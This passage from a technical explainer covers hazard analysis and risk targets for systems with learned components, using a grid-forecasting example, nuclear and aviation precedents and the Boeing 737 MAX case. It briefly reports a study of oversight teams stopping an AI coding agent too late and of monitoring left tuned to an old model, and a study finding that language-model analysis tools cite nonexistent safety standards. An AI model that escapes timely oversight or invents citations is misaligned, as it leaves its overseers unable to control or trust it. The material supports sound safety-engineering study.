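- The transmission operator must hold enough reserve to cover the largest plausible market reaction to a forecast it publishes.
- It must also record what it published and when, so that the supplier can separate the traders' reactions from other causes of imbalance.
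- The supplier must test each new version on a simulated market whose traders react to the forecast.

The regulator could also stop the operator from publishing the forecast. That would prevent the reaction, but traders would lose information that normally helps them correct imbalances.

### What a learned component changes

In step four, the analyst needs to know a controller's assumptions about the process it controls, which STPA analysts call its process model. If engineers wrote the controller, the analyst can read the assumptions in the code. For example, a conventional forecasting program might contain a line that limits how much wind power can drop in 15 minutes, and the analyst can ask whether the limit is right. A neural network may have learned a similar limit from its training data, but the limit is spread over thousands or millions of numbers, so the analyst has to infer it from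 tests.

The analyst also can't list everything the component might do. If the forecaster has 20 inputs and the analyst sorts each into only ten bands, there are 10²⁰ combinations. A computer that tried a million every second would need about three million years. The analyst therefore has to choose which conditions to test, and the hazards from step one are a good guide. For H-1, cold, windless evenings matter much more than mild Sundays.

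The third change is that the training pipeline becomes part of the control structure. Someone selects the data, defines the error that training should minimise, and decides when a new version is good enough to install. Conventional software normally changes its behaviour only when a programmer edits the code or its settings, but a learned component can also change because a data engineer removed last January's records as outliers. If those records covered the stressed intervals, this apparently harmless edit has made H-1 more likely. An analyst whose control structure starts at the model will miss this cause.

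*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. A transmission operator might use reinforcement learning to train a single program that issues reserve requests directly. The analyst would then have even less to read, because the program produces no separate forecast.

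The first step of RL-STPA is the same as in ordinary STPA. In the second, analysts divide the task into phases instead of drawing a control structure. They then test the trained program in each phase separately and look for unsafe actions in its recorded behaviour. To find the causes, they disturb the sensors, motors and surroundings by increasing amounts and note where the behaviour becomes dangerous. They use the results to limit where people may use the program and to train it further.

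The case study was a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. After 20 million training steps, Senczyszyn and colleagues tested how well it could fly around a tree.

| Conditions | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
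| One tree, wind of 18 m/s | 40% |
| Cluster of three trees, no wind | 90% |

The first row is more worrying than its perfect success rate makes it look. In still air the drone got past the tree in all 20 runs, but it also came closer than 0.25 metres, so it entered the hazardous state without suffering the loss. Similarly, a grid forecaster could leave the grid short of reserve on some evenings for years without a loss, if no large shortfall happened on those evenings.

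Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second around obstacles like those in its training. This conclusion is generous, because the drone failed 5% of its runs at that wind speed. They added wind and a penalty for flying too close to the drone's training, but left the results for a later paper, so the case does not show that feeding hazards back into training works. They also acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find every loss scenario and that simulation may miss some.

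Splitting the task into phases also replaces the control structure, which is where STPA accounts for people and organisations. For example, the drone study includes no dispatcher who decides whether to fly in a gale. For the grid example, it would be better to keep the control structure and add the disturbance tests to step four. The analyst could delay the weather data by an hour or shift the wind forecast by 10%, for instance, and see whether the reserve request becomes too small.

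### Trials on frontier AI

Since 2025, researchers have also tried STPA on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to the safeguards around an AI research agent and concludes that it can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to analyse a typical AI developer that uses a coding agent on its own software. It identified six losses and eight hazards. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team stops the agent too late, after it has done damage. Even if everyone does their job, a slow decision procedure or a warning waiting in a queue could cause this delay. A grid control room has the same problem if the supervisor needs ten minutes to approve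 an override and the frequency falls within two minutes.

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. They used one to look for gaps in the documents that describe how an organisation should run a system, and found that the published frameworks name someone who can expand the use of a model but nobody who can restrict it. They used the other, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to examine how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. They found that when a developer upgrades its model overnight, the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. The grid example would have the same problem if the supplier retrained the forecaster after supervisors had learned when to distrust it.

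These findings came from models of the organisation, and testing the AI model alone would not have produced them. But Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. The study shows that the method can be applied to a learned system and produces plausible results, not that it prevents accidents.

### Comparisons on the same system

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. They developed STPA, so independent evidence matters.

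Turner and colleagues give a more mixed account of STPA. They draw on a study by the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, which examined FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and a fifth method on digital controls. They agree that STPA is strong on interactions between controllers and on human decisions. But they find it tedious for complex systems, and say it does not examine single component failures unless the analyst takes each feedback signal in isolation, which defeats the purpose of STPA. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA finds everything the other methods find. They suggest combining methods, for example using STPA to identify the critical parts and FMEA to examine how those parts fail.

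The most detailed trial took place at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes workshops in which 59 staff members, from summer hires to people with over 20 years' experience, learned STPA. Participants worked in randomly assigned groups of two to eight, using descriptions of two real nuclear systems. Professional teams using standard methods had overlooked flaws in both systems, and those flaws had later led to real events. The participants did not know this, but every group found real flaws, and teams of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

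It is impressive that beginners found flaws that professionals had missed. But the trial cannot show that STPA is better than the older methods in general, because it used only systems on which those methods had already failed. A fair comparison would include systems where FMEA or fault trees had found the problem, give some groups the older methods and the same amount of time, and count false alarms. The participants also knew they were doing an exercise, so they had more reason to suspect a flaw than a design team would. The lead author, John Thomas, also co-wrote the handbook.

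The other comparisons have similar limits. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018), a set of slides for the NRC, reports a blind test on the flow controller of a reactor's emergency cooling system. The controller had been involved in events in which no component failed, and STPA identified the problem. In *STPA vs. HAZOP vs. FTA vs. FMEA*, Thomas (2020) applies all four methods to one industrial cooling system, but according to a disclaimer, the STPA results were chosen to show key differences between the methods. Examples chosen that way are useful for teaching but can't show how often STPA does better.

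The evidence favours adding STPA to the older methods over replacing them. The NRC participants also called it a complement to the agency's existing practice. Several industries already use it. *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists standards and guides for cars, civil aircraft, defence equipment and digital controls in nuclear plants.

### The labour, and whether language models can do it

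STPA produces a lot of paperwork. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions, four for each control action. Each unsafe control action can have four kinds of loss scenario, for a total of 320 scenarios. If a team of four spent half an hour on each scenario, the work would take 640 person-hours, or about 16 working weeks for one person.

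A transmission operator can afford this analysis for a system that could black out a region, but a small waterworks might struggle. The work can also pay for itself. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects; correcting them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The operator doesn't have to start again each time the supplier retrains the model, because the control structure and most of the unsafe control actions stay the same. The team can concentrate on the scenarios that depend on the model's behaviour.

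Language models can draft parts of an STPA analysis. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers who knew STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios as correct and useful. Earlier studies had found that about half or fewer of such outputs were correct.

The scenarios' high score probably overstates the model's performance. The prompt included the handbook's example hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those, so at most 28 were on topic. One concerned a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The reviewers still marked all 22 as correct and useful, although they would have been little use for analysing aircraft brakes. The braking example also comes from the handbook, which may have been in the model's training data.

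A language model can also list too many hazards. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. It listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, then merged them into 50 under the researchers' supervision. Some were useful and unexpected, such as recommending trails in dangerous conditions. But 50 is at least five times as many as the handbook recommends, and the researchers deliberately included harms such as poorly personalised recommendations. Including harms of this kind in the analysis of a control room would make H-1 hard to find in the list.

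In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran the same STPA tool with five language models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The tool listed an average of 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system, depending on the model. Tetteh and colleagues warn that without safeguards, such tools cite safety standards that do not exist, write constraints too vague to test and keep no record of how they reached a result.

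Their solution is to let ordinary code control the structure of the analysis. For every control action, the code creates an entry for each of the four types, and the language model must fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. Other checks reject vague words such as "adequate" and compare cited standards with a reference list. Tetteh and colleagues also gave the model 21 written principles, which raised its average safety score on 20 deliberately tricky requests from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2.

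The forced entries guarantee completeness only for the controllers and actions already in the control structure, which the language model drafts freely. If it leaves out the market participants, the code will create no entries for them and the analysis will still look complete. Stronger models will probably make fewer such mistakes. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse itself, a stronger pair of models identified all eight safeguards they were looking for, while a weaker pair identified three. But even a very good model can't account for the transmission operator publishing its forecasts unless someone provides that information. A sensible division of labour is for people who know the control room to draw the control structure and for a language model to help with the hundreds of entries that follow.

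### Dependence on the analyst

Human analysts also produce different results. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other people using the same sources would probably have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. They describe this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection rather than remove them. FMEA and fault trees have the same weakness, since someone has to think of a failure before adding it to the table or tree.

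It is still a serious problem for a regulator if two competent teams can produce different hazard lists, because an inspector who receives one list has no simple way of knowing what is missing. The NRC participants wrote that the agency had no criteria for judging whether the people who carry out an STPA are competent, and no guidance for reviewing the result. They were most concerned about cases where a plant would rely on the analysis instead of installing a backup system of a different design. The title of a talk by Gutierrez and Cook (2024), *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility*, indicates that NRC staff had gone on to a nuclear case study by April 2024.

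As a remedy, the NRC trial suggests a team of at least four people from different backgrounds, with an experienced STPA facilitator. In the grid example, the four might be a control-room supervisor, a data scientist from the supplier, a protection engineer and someone who has worked as a trader. The trader is the most likely of them to notice that publishing the forecast could make it wrong.

### No ranking by likelihood

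STPA assumes the worst case, so the analyst lists every action that could lead to a hazard, however rare the conditions. The analyst can rank these actions by the severity of the losses they lead to, but STPA has no step for estimating how often they will happen. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards at all, because they had no data on frequency and any numbers would have seemed more precise than they were.

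Leveson and Thomas regard this as a strength. They argue that calculating a probability requires failures to be random, and that software and human failures are not random. They also cite an airliner's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had predicted one venting incident in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

That case is a good reason to distrust estimates made before there is much experience, but such estimates are still necessary. The NRC staff concluded that STPA and probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often losses should occur, complement each other. In their view, STPA is better at finding design flaws and unusual states, and its results can improve the calculation, especially for causes that defeat several barriers at once. In the grid example, a frozen weather feed and a market reaction both lead to H-1, and so to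 the same losses. If the transmission operator can afford to address only one of them this year, it needs to know how often each is likely to happen.

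## Setting risk targets and dividing them among barriers

The transmission operator has to estimate how often each cause would lead to uncontrolled load shedding, and also decide how often it can accept such an event. That accepted frequency is a risk target, and engineers work backwards from it to determine how reliable each barrier must be. Aviation and nuclear power have both done this for about half a century, in different ways.

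### Aviation's limit of one in a billion

An aircraft manufacturer asks what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions, such as braking, stopped working or worked incorrectly. It sorts the results, called failure conditions, into five classes of severity. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's guidance for airliners, more severe failure conditions have to be rarer.

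| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Passengers lose their in-flight films | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
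| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limits are orders of magnitude, and in the two worst classes a result up to three times the limit can still pass.

*CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European regulator EASA, explains where the last figure comes from. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one serious accident per 10 million flight hours from all system failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion flight hours. EASA acknowledges that the figure of 100 was arbitrary. The limits date from the Concorde programme, and the FAA has kept them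 because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so nobody can confirm the figure by flying the aircraft. Engineers calculate it from failures that are common enough to measure. Suppose a catastrophe requires two faults, one of which can stay hidden until someone checks for it. If the hidden fault is present on 1 flight in 1,000, the other must occur no more than about once in a million hours to meet the target, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000. If the other fault is ten times as frequent, the hidden one must be present on no more than 1 flight in 10,000.

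The guidance also limits how unevenly a designer can divide a risk target among barriers. One of its examples combines a fault that has a 1 in 4 million chance of occurring during a 2.5-hour flight with a hidden fault that is present on 4 flights in 1,000. Together they would cause a catastrophe about once in 2.5 billion flight hours, which is within the limit. The design is still unacceptable because the hidden fault is present more often than the 1 flight in 1,000 that the guidance allows.

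With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This rule would be demanding for a control room. If the supervisor judges the grid's state from the model's forecast, a bad forecast and the supervisor's failure to notice it would count as a single failure.

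These calculations work for parts that wear out or break, but not for programming mistakes. *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from EASA's predecessor, the JAA, left software out because it isn't feasible to estimate how many errors remain in a program after testing. Aviation regulators instead require manufacturers to develop a system more rigorously when the effects of its failure would be more severe. DO-178, the aviation software standard, has levels from A, for software whose malfunction could be catastrophic, to E, for software that cannot affect safety. At level C, the tests have to run every statement in the program at least once. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

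This kind of rigour reveals little about a neural network. The program that runs the network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions with different numbers, so a single forecast may execute nearly every statement in it. A supplier could therefore pass the level C test with data from one mild Sunday, without learning how well the network forecasts for cold evenings.

### Event trees and core damage

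Nuclear engineers also calculate how often they expect the whole plant to have an accident. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, combines event trees with fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes. An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and splits at each barrier into a branch where the barrier works and one where it fails. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that sequence.

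Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The plant then needs its emergency cooling, and engineers use a fault tree to calculate how often the emergency cooling fails. Each of its two pumps fails 1 time in 50. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1/50 × 1/50 = 0.0004 of cases. The pumps share a power supply, which fails in another 0.0006 of cases, so emergency cooling fails in about 0.001 of cases. With 0.001 pipe breaks a year, this sequence damages the core 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 times a year, or once in a million years. If the containment building then fails 1 time in 10, radioactive material escapes once in 10 million years.

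The analyst repeats this for every initiating event the team can think of and adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core. The total is the core damage frequency. The usual benchmark is one event in 10,000 reactor-years, or one a century for a fleet of 100 reactors.

*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* reports that the NRC adopted this benchmark for large-scale core melts for a trial period in 1983. The NRC left it out of the final policy in 1986 but kept it as a subsidiary goal. The 1986 policy instead contains two health objectives. The first is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying in other accidents for people living within a mile of the plant. If 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, the plant may add 5 in 10 million. The second applies the same 0.1% to cancer deaths among people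 within ten miles. The policy also proposed that large releases of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The NRC treats all of these as goals rather than limits.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study introduced this method for commercial reactors and is also the best-known example of its misuse. The US Atomic Energy Commission started the study in 1972 to advise Congress on a law about liability for nuclear accidents. The NRC had taken over by the time the final report came out in October 1975. The NRC announced that a person living near a nuclear plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying from injuries in a reactor accident, and praised the report as an "objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk.

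After a congressman expressed misgivings, the NRC had outside experts review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had understated the uncertainty. The study lacked data on many failures, used the wrong statistics in places, and could not quantify common-cause failures, where one event defeats several barriers. Some flaws made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the study gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise, which had helped during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. The reviewers also criticised the study's executive summary, the part that the public and policymakers read, for playing down the uncertainty and the consequences of accidents.

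Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience had already shown.

In January 1979, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the study's overall risk estimate reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs or accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

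### As low as reasonably practicable

A company with a fixed risk target may stop improving once it has met it. British law requires employers to go further and reduce risks to their workers and the public to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the courts established that a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

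*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the guide in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains its decisions. Under the guide, a risk of death to a member of the public is normally unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable.

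Suppose a grid operator already meets a target of one loss in 100 years, and could halve the risk by paying £400,000 a year for a second weather feed. If a loss would do £100 million of harm, with deaths and injuries converted into money, the feed prevents (0.01 − 0.005) × £100 million = £500,000 of harm in an average year. The operator should buy the feed, and probably should even at £600,000 a year, because a cost slightly above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

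American nuclear policy, by contrast, called for no further cost-benefit analysis if a plant met all the design objectives. The policy, which the NRC set in 1983, valued preventing each person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up across a population, at $1,000.

ALARP depends less on an accurate estimate of total risk, since the operator mainly has to estimate how much a precaution would change the risk. That estimate can also be wrong, and it's often unclear when a precaution's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ALARP also doesn't give suppliers a number to design to, so engineers tend to combine it with a numerical risk target.

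### The calculation for the grid example

The transmission operator in the grid example decides to accept one loss in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. It adds a monitor as a second barrier. The monitor is a separate program that checks each forecast and requests a cautious amount of reserve if the forecast looks wrong. It misses 1 in 10 dangerous under-forecasts, and the supervisor misses 1 in 10 of those that get past the monitor. The operator cautiously assumes that every error that gets past both barriers leads to a loss. All the numbers are again invented.

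An under-forecast is dangerous only in the 350 or so stressed intervals a year. If p is the probability that the model makes a dangerous under-forecast in a stressed interval, then:

- Losses per year = 350 × p × 1/10 × 1/10 = 3.5p
- To meet the target, 3.5p must be at most 0.01
- p is therefore at most 0.01 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.0029, or about 1 in 350

The target therefore allows the model about one dangerous under-forecast a year. A model that got 99% of stressed intervals right would miss the target, because its 3.5 dangerous under-forecasts a year would lead to 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.035 losses a year, or one every 29 years, even with both barriers working.

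Now suppose that the supervisor has no information except the model's forecast and so catches none of its errors:

- Losses per year = 350 × p × 1/10 × 1 = 35p
- p is therefore at most 0.01 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.00029, or about 1 in 3,500

The model may now make only one dangerous under-forecast every 10 years. If the operator buys a model that just meets the first limit and later discovers that its supervisors catch none of these errors, the operator can expect a loss every 10 years instead of every 100.

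The same calculation shows what the operator can trade between the model and its barriers.

| Monitor misses | Supervisor misses | Limit for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 350 |
| 1 in 10 | All | 1 in 3,500 |
| 1 in 100 | All | 1 in 350 |
| All | All | 1 in 35,000 |

A monitor that is ten times better makes up for a supervisor who catches nothing. It may also be easier to build than a model that is ten times better, because it only has to recognise a dangerous forecast, not produce a good one.

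Aviation engineers would object to the supervisor's 1 in 10, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. The manufacturer has to verify that the crew will receive a warning, recognise it and have time to act. If they will, the manufacturer assumes in its analysis that they act correctly. Otherwise, it has to change the task or the system. Nuclear analysts do estimate probabilities for human error, and the grid example follows them because a supervisor who checks 35,040 forecasts a year will miss some.

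### The dispute over the numbers

Leveson mainly objects that such calculations leave out design errors, software and management, which cause many accidents. The grid calculation, for example, omits the data engineer who deleted last January's records and the manager who halved the night shift. The deletion could raise p, and the smaller shift could raise the supervisor's chance of failure from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, but neither action has a failure rate that anyone could look up.

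The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates her point. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. American investigators reported that Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of this software in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. The severity class determines how much analysis and care a system gets, so this misjudgement affected the work that followed, and calculating the sensor's failure rate would not have revealed it.

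Aviation regulators accept much of this. The FAA says its numbers apply only to causes that are "statistically controllable", and that a calculated result of one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

Risk analysts reply that the calculation exposes weak points even when its total is uncertain. In the reactor with two pumps, the shared power supply causes more than half of the cooling failures, so a second supply would help more than a third pump. This holds even if every probability in the fault tree is somewhat wrong. Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method to map accident sequences even where data were poor, as long as analysts did not invent numbers for things they could not quantify. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said that regulators should direct their resources to the weaknesses the method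 reveals.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania soon supported this. Ten weeks after the NRC disowned the study's overall figure, a valve at the plant stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor partly melted. Although its overall figure was unreliable, the Reactor Safety Study had identified small losses of coolant and human errors as important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect these findings.

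The operator's choice between the two loss scenarios also tests the analysts' reply. Suppose the monitor checks the age of the weather data and compares each forecast with similar past days. It will catch most frozen feeds, but it cannot predict how traders will react to today's forecast.

| Cause | Dangerous under-forecasts per year | Monitor misses | Supervisor misses | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
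| Frozen weather feed | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.005 |
| Market reaction | 0.1 | All | 1 in 10 | 0.01 |

The market reaction is five times rarer but causes twice as many losses overall, so the operator should deal with it first. This ranking stays the same if both frequency estimates are too low by a factor of ten. But it reverses if the operator has overestimated the frequency of the market reaction alone by more than a factor of two, which could easily happen with so little data.

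The finding that the monitor offers no protection against the market reaction is more robust, because it doesn't depend on any frequencies. A careful STPA team could have found it too. The calculation also shows that the market reaction alone would use up the entire target of 0.01 losses a year, which gives the operator a strong argument when asking for money to fix it.

### Why a model's failure probability is hard to defend

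A valve manufacturer can test thousands of identical valves and count how many stick. A trained forecasting model, by contrast, does not wear out and normally gives the same output for the same input. The randomness in its failures comes from the grid, which determines how often the model receives inputs it handles badly. A figure of 1 in 350 therefore describes the model together with a particular mix of weather, wind farms and traders. The figure can change when a new wind farm opens, even if the model is unchanged, or when the model is retrained.

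Engineers usually justify confidence in a critical component by showing that they understand how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this is currently very difficult for machine learning, and that the remaining black-box methods, such as random testing, provide very low confidence. In the grid example, confidence is also hard to gain because an acceptable model makes only about one dangerous under-forecast a year, so a year without one is weak evidence that a model is acceptable.

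The multiplication is also open to question, because it requires the monitor's miss rate of 1 in 10 to hold on the evenings when the model is wrong. If the model is wrong because the weather is unlike anything in its records, the monitor may miss the error for the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that a second, independently developed component makes a system more reliable, but warn that it is very difficult to say by how much.

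They also distinguish between how safe a system is and how confident its assessors are in that judgement. The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose the operator's experts are 95% confident that the model's rate is 1 in 350, but think that if they are wrong, it could be as bad as 1 in 10. The average of the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, is:

- 0.95 × 1/350 + 0.05 × 1/10 ≈ 0.0027 + 0.005 = 0.0077, or about 1 in 130

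With both barriers working, losses average 3.5 × 0.0077 ≈ 0.027 a year, or one every 37 years. Nearly two-thirds of the risk comes from the 5% chance that the experts are wrong. The NRC chose averages of this kind for its safety goals in 1986, but stressed that it was still necessary to understand the uncertainty behind them.

The limit of 1 in 350 is still useful as a requirement because the operator can calculate it from its own grid and barriers without knowing anything about the model. It is much harder to show that a particular model meets the limit.

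### Who sets the target for AI

In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers have to show that they stay within it. Özcan finds that AI companies mostly govern themselves.

Rules from 2025 leave many of these decisions to developers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has them write their own criteria for accepting a risk, based largely on what a model can do. A California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers set their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose such a risk. Both schemes apply to the most capable general-purpose models, not to grid-forecasting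 models. They resemble aviation's severity classes but, unlike aviation's rules, set no maximum frequency.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard how much risk is tolerable as a social and political question whose answer varies between technologies. They report that people have judged deaths caused by autonomous vehicles to be 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. They also warn that minor risks can become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. One loss in 100 years may be a reasonable target for a single transmission operator, but if 50 operators each just met it, they would together average 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 losses a year, or one every two years.

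## Checking what people are expected to catch

The grid calculation assumed that the supervisor misses only 1 in 10 of the dangerous under-forecasts that get past the monitor. Nobody measured that figure, and if the supervisor misses all of them, the operator can expect ten times as many losses. Safety assessments often rely on a person in this way. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Three Mile Island accident show that the assumption can fail even when people are qualified and trying hard.

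### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, also gives a commercial reason: MCAS made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

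MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse it with trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To prevent this, pilots had to flip two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and then turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

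The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Two flight control computers alternated running it, and each read the sensor on its own side. One faulty sensor could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly.

MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed a larger correction at low speeds, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the end of its travel.

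### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the middle of aviation's five severity classes. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the American accident investigators at the NTSB, lists the assumptions about pilots behind this rating. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the control column and follow memorised emergency procedures. KNKT adds that Boeing expected a response within three seconds. The assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

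Boeing did check the rating with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots recovered. But it did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. On the real aircraft, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which triggers warnings that the two sides disagree. It can also activate the stick shaker, which loudly vibrates the control column to warn of an impending stall. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to study how pilots responded to MCAS regardless of the cause. As a result, the simulator pilots had a single clear problem to solve instead of the several confusing ones that the airline pilots faced.

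KNKT is inconsistent about whether Boeing tested the larger movement. In one passage it relays Boeing's account that pilots tried the movement at low speed in the simulator and rated it minor, but in its analysis it says that no simulator test went to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not test repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots discussed them and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each movement before the next.

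The rating then determined how thoroughly Boeing had to analyze the failure. For a "major" failure, Boeing did not have to do a fault tree or a failure mode and effects analysis, and KNKT argues that the latter would have exposed the dependence on a single sensor. KNKT also argues that a "hazardous" rating, one class higher, would have ruled out the design, because it requires a failure rate below 1 in 10 million flight hours and the sensors on the MAX failed about once per million hours.

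That estimate is based on very few flight hours. KNKT also reports 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s over 17 years and 240 million flight hours, mostly due to these sensors. That is about one in 10 million hours, so a manufacturer could have argued that the design met even the "hazardous" limit. A "catastrophic" rating would have made compliance much harder to argue, because under that rating the FAA allows almost no single failure, however rare. The assumption about pilots therefore mattered more than the sensor's failure rate.

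### Three flights with the same kind of fault

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. That evening the aircraft took off for Jakarta with 182 passengers, and the stick shaker started at once.

The captain knew about the new sensor. He handed control to the first officer, whose display was working, then compared both displays with a standby instrument and confirmed that his own was wrong. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain then noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used the cutout switches. They flew on to Jakarta.

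This crew saved the aircraft, but they used the cutout switches only after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations. The captain's written reports mentioned the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The engineers therefore did not know how serious the fault was, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

The next crew, on Lion Air flight 610, did not work out what was wrong. The captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of the first activation, roughly as Boeing had assumed, but used the trim switches only after MCAS had been pushing the nose down for ten seconds. KNKT explains that he was responding to the force on the column, because he did not know MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

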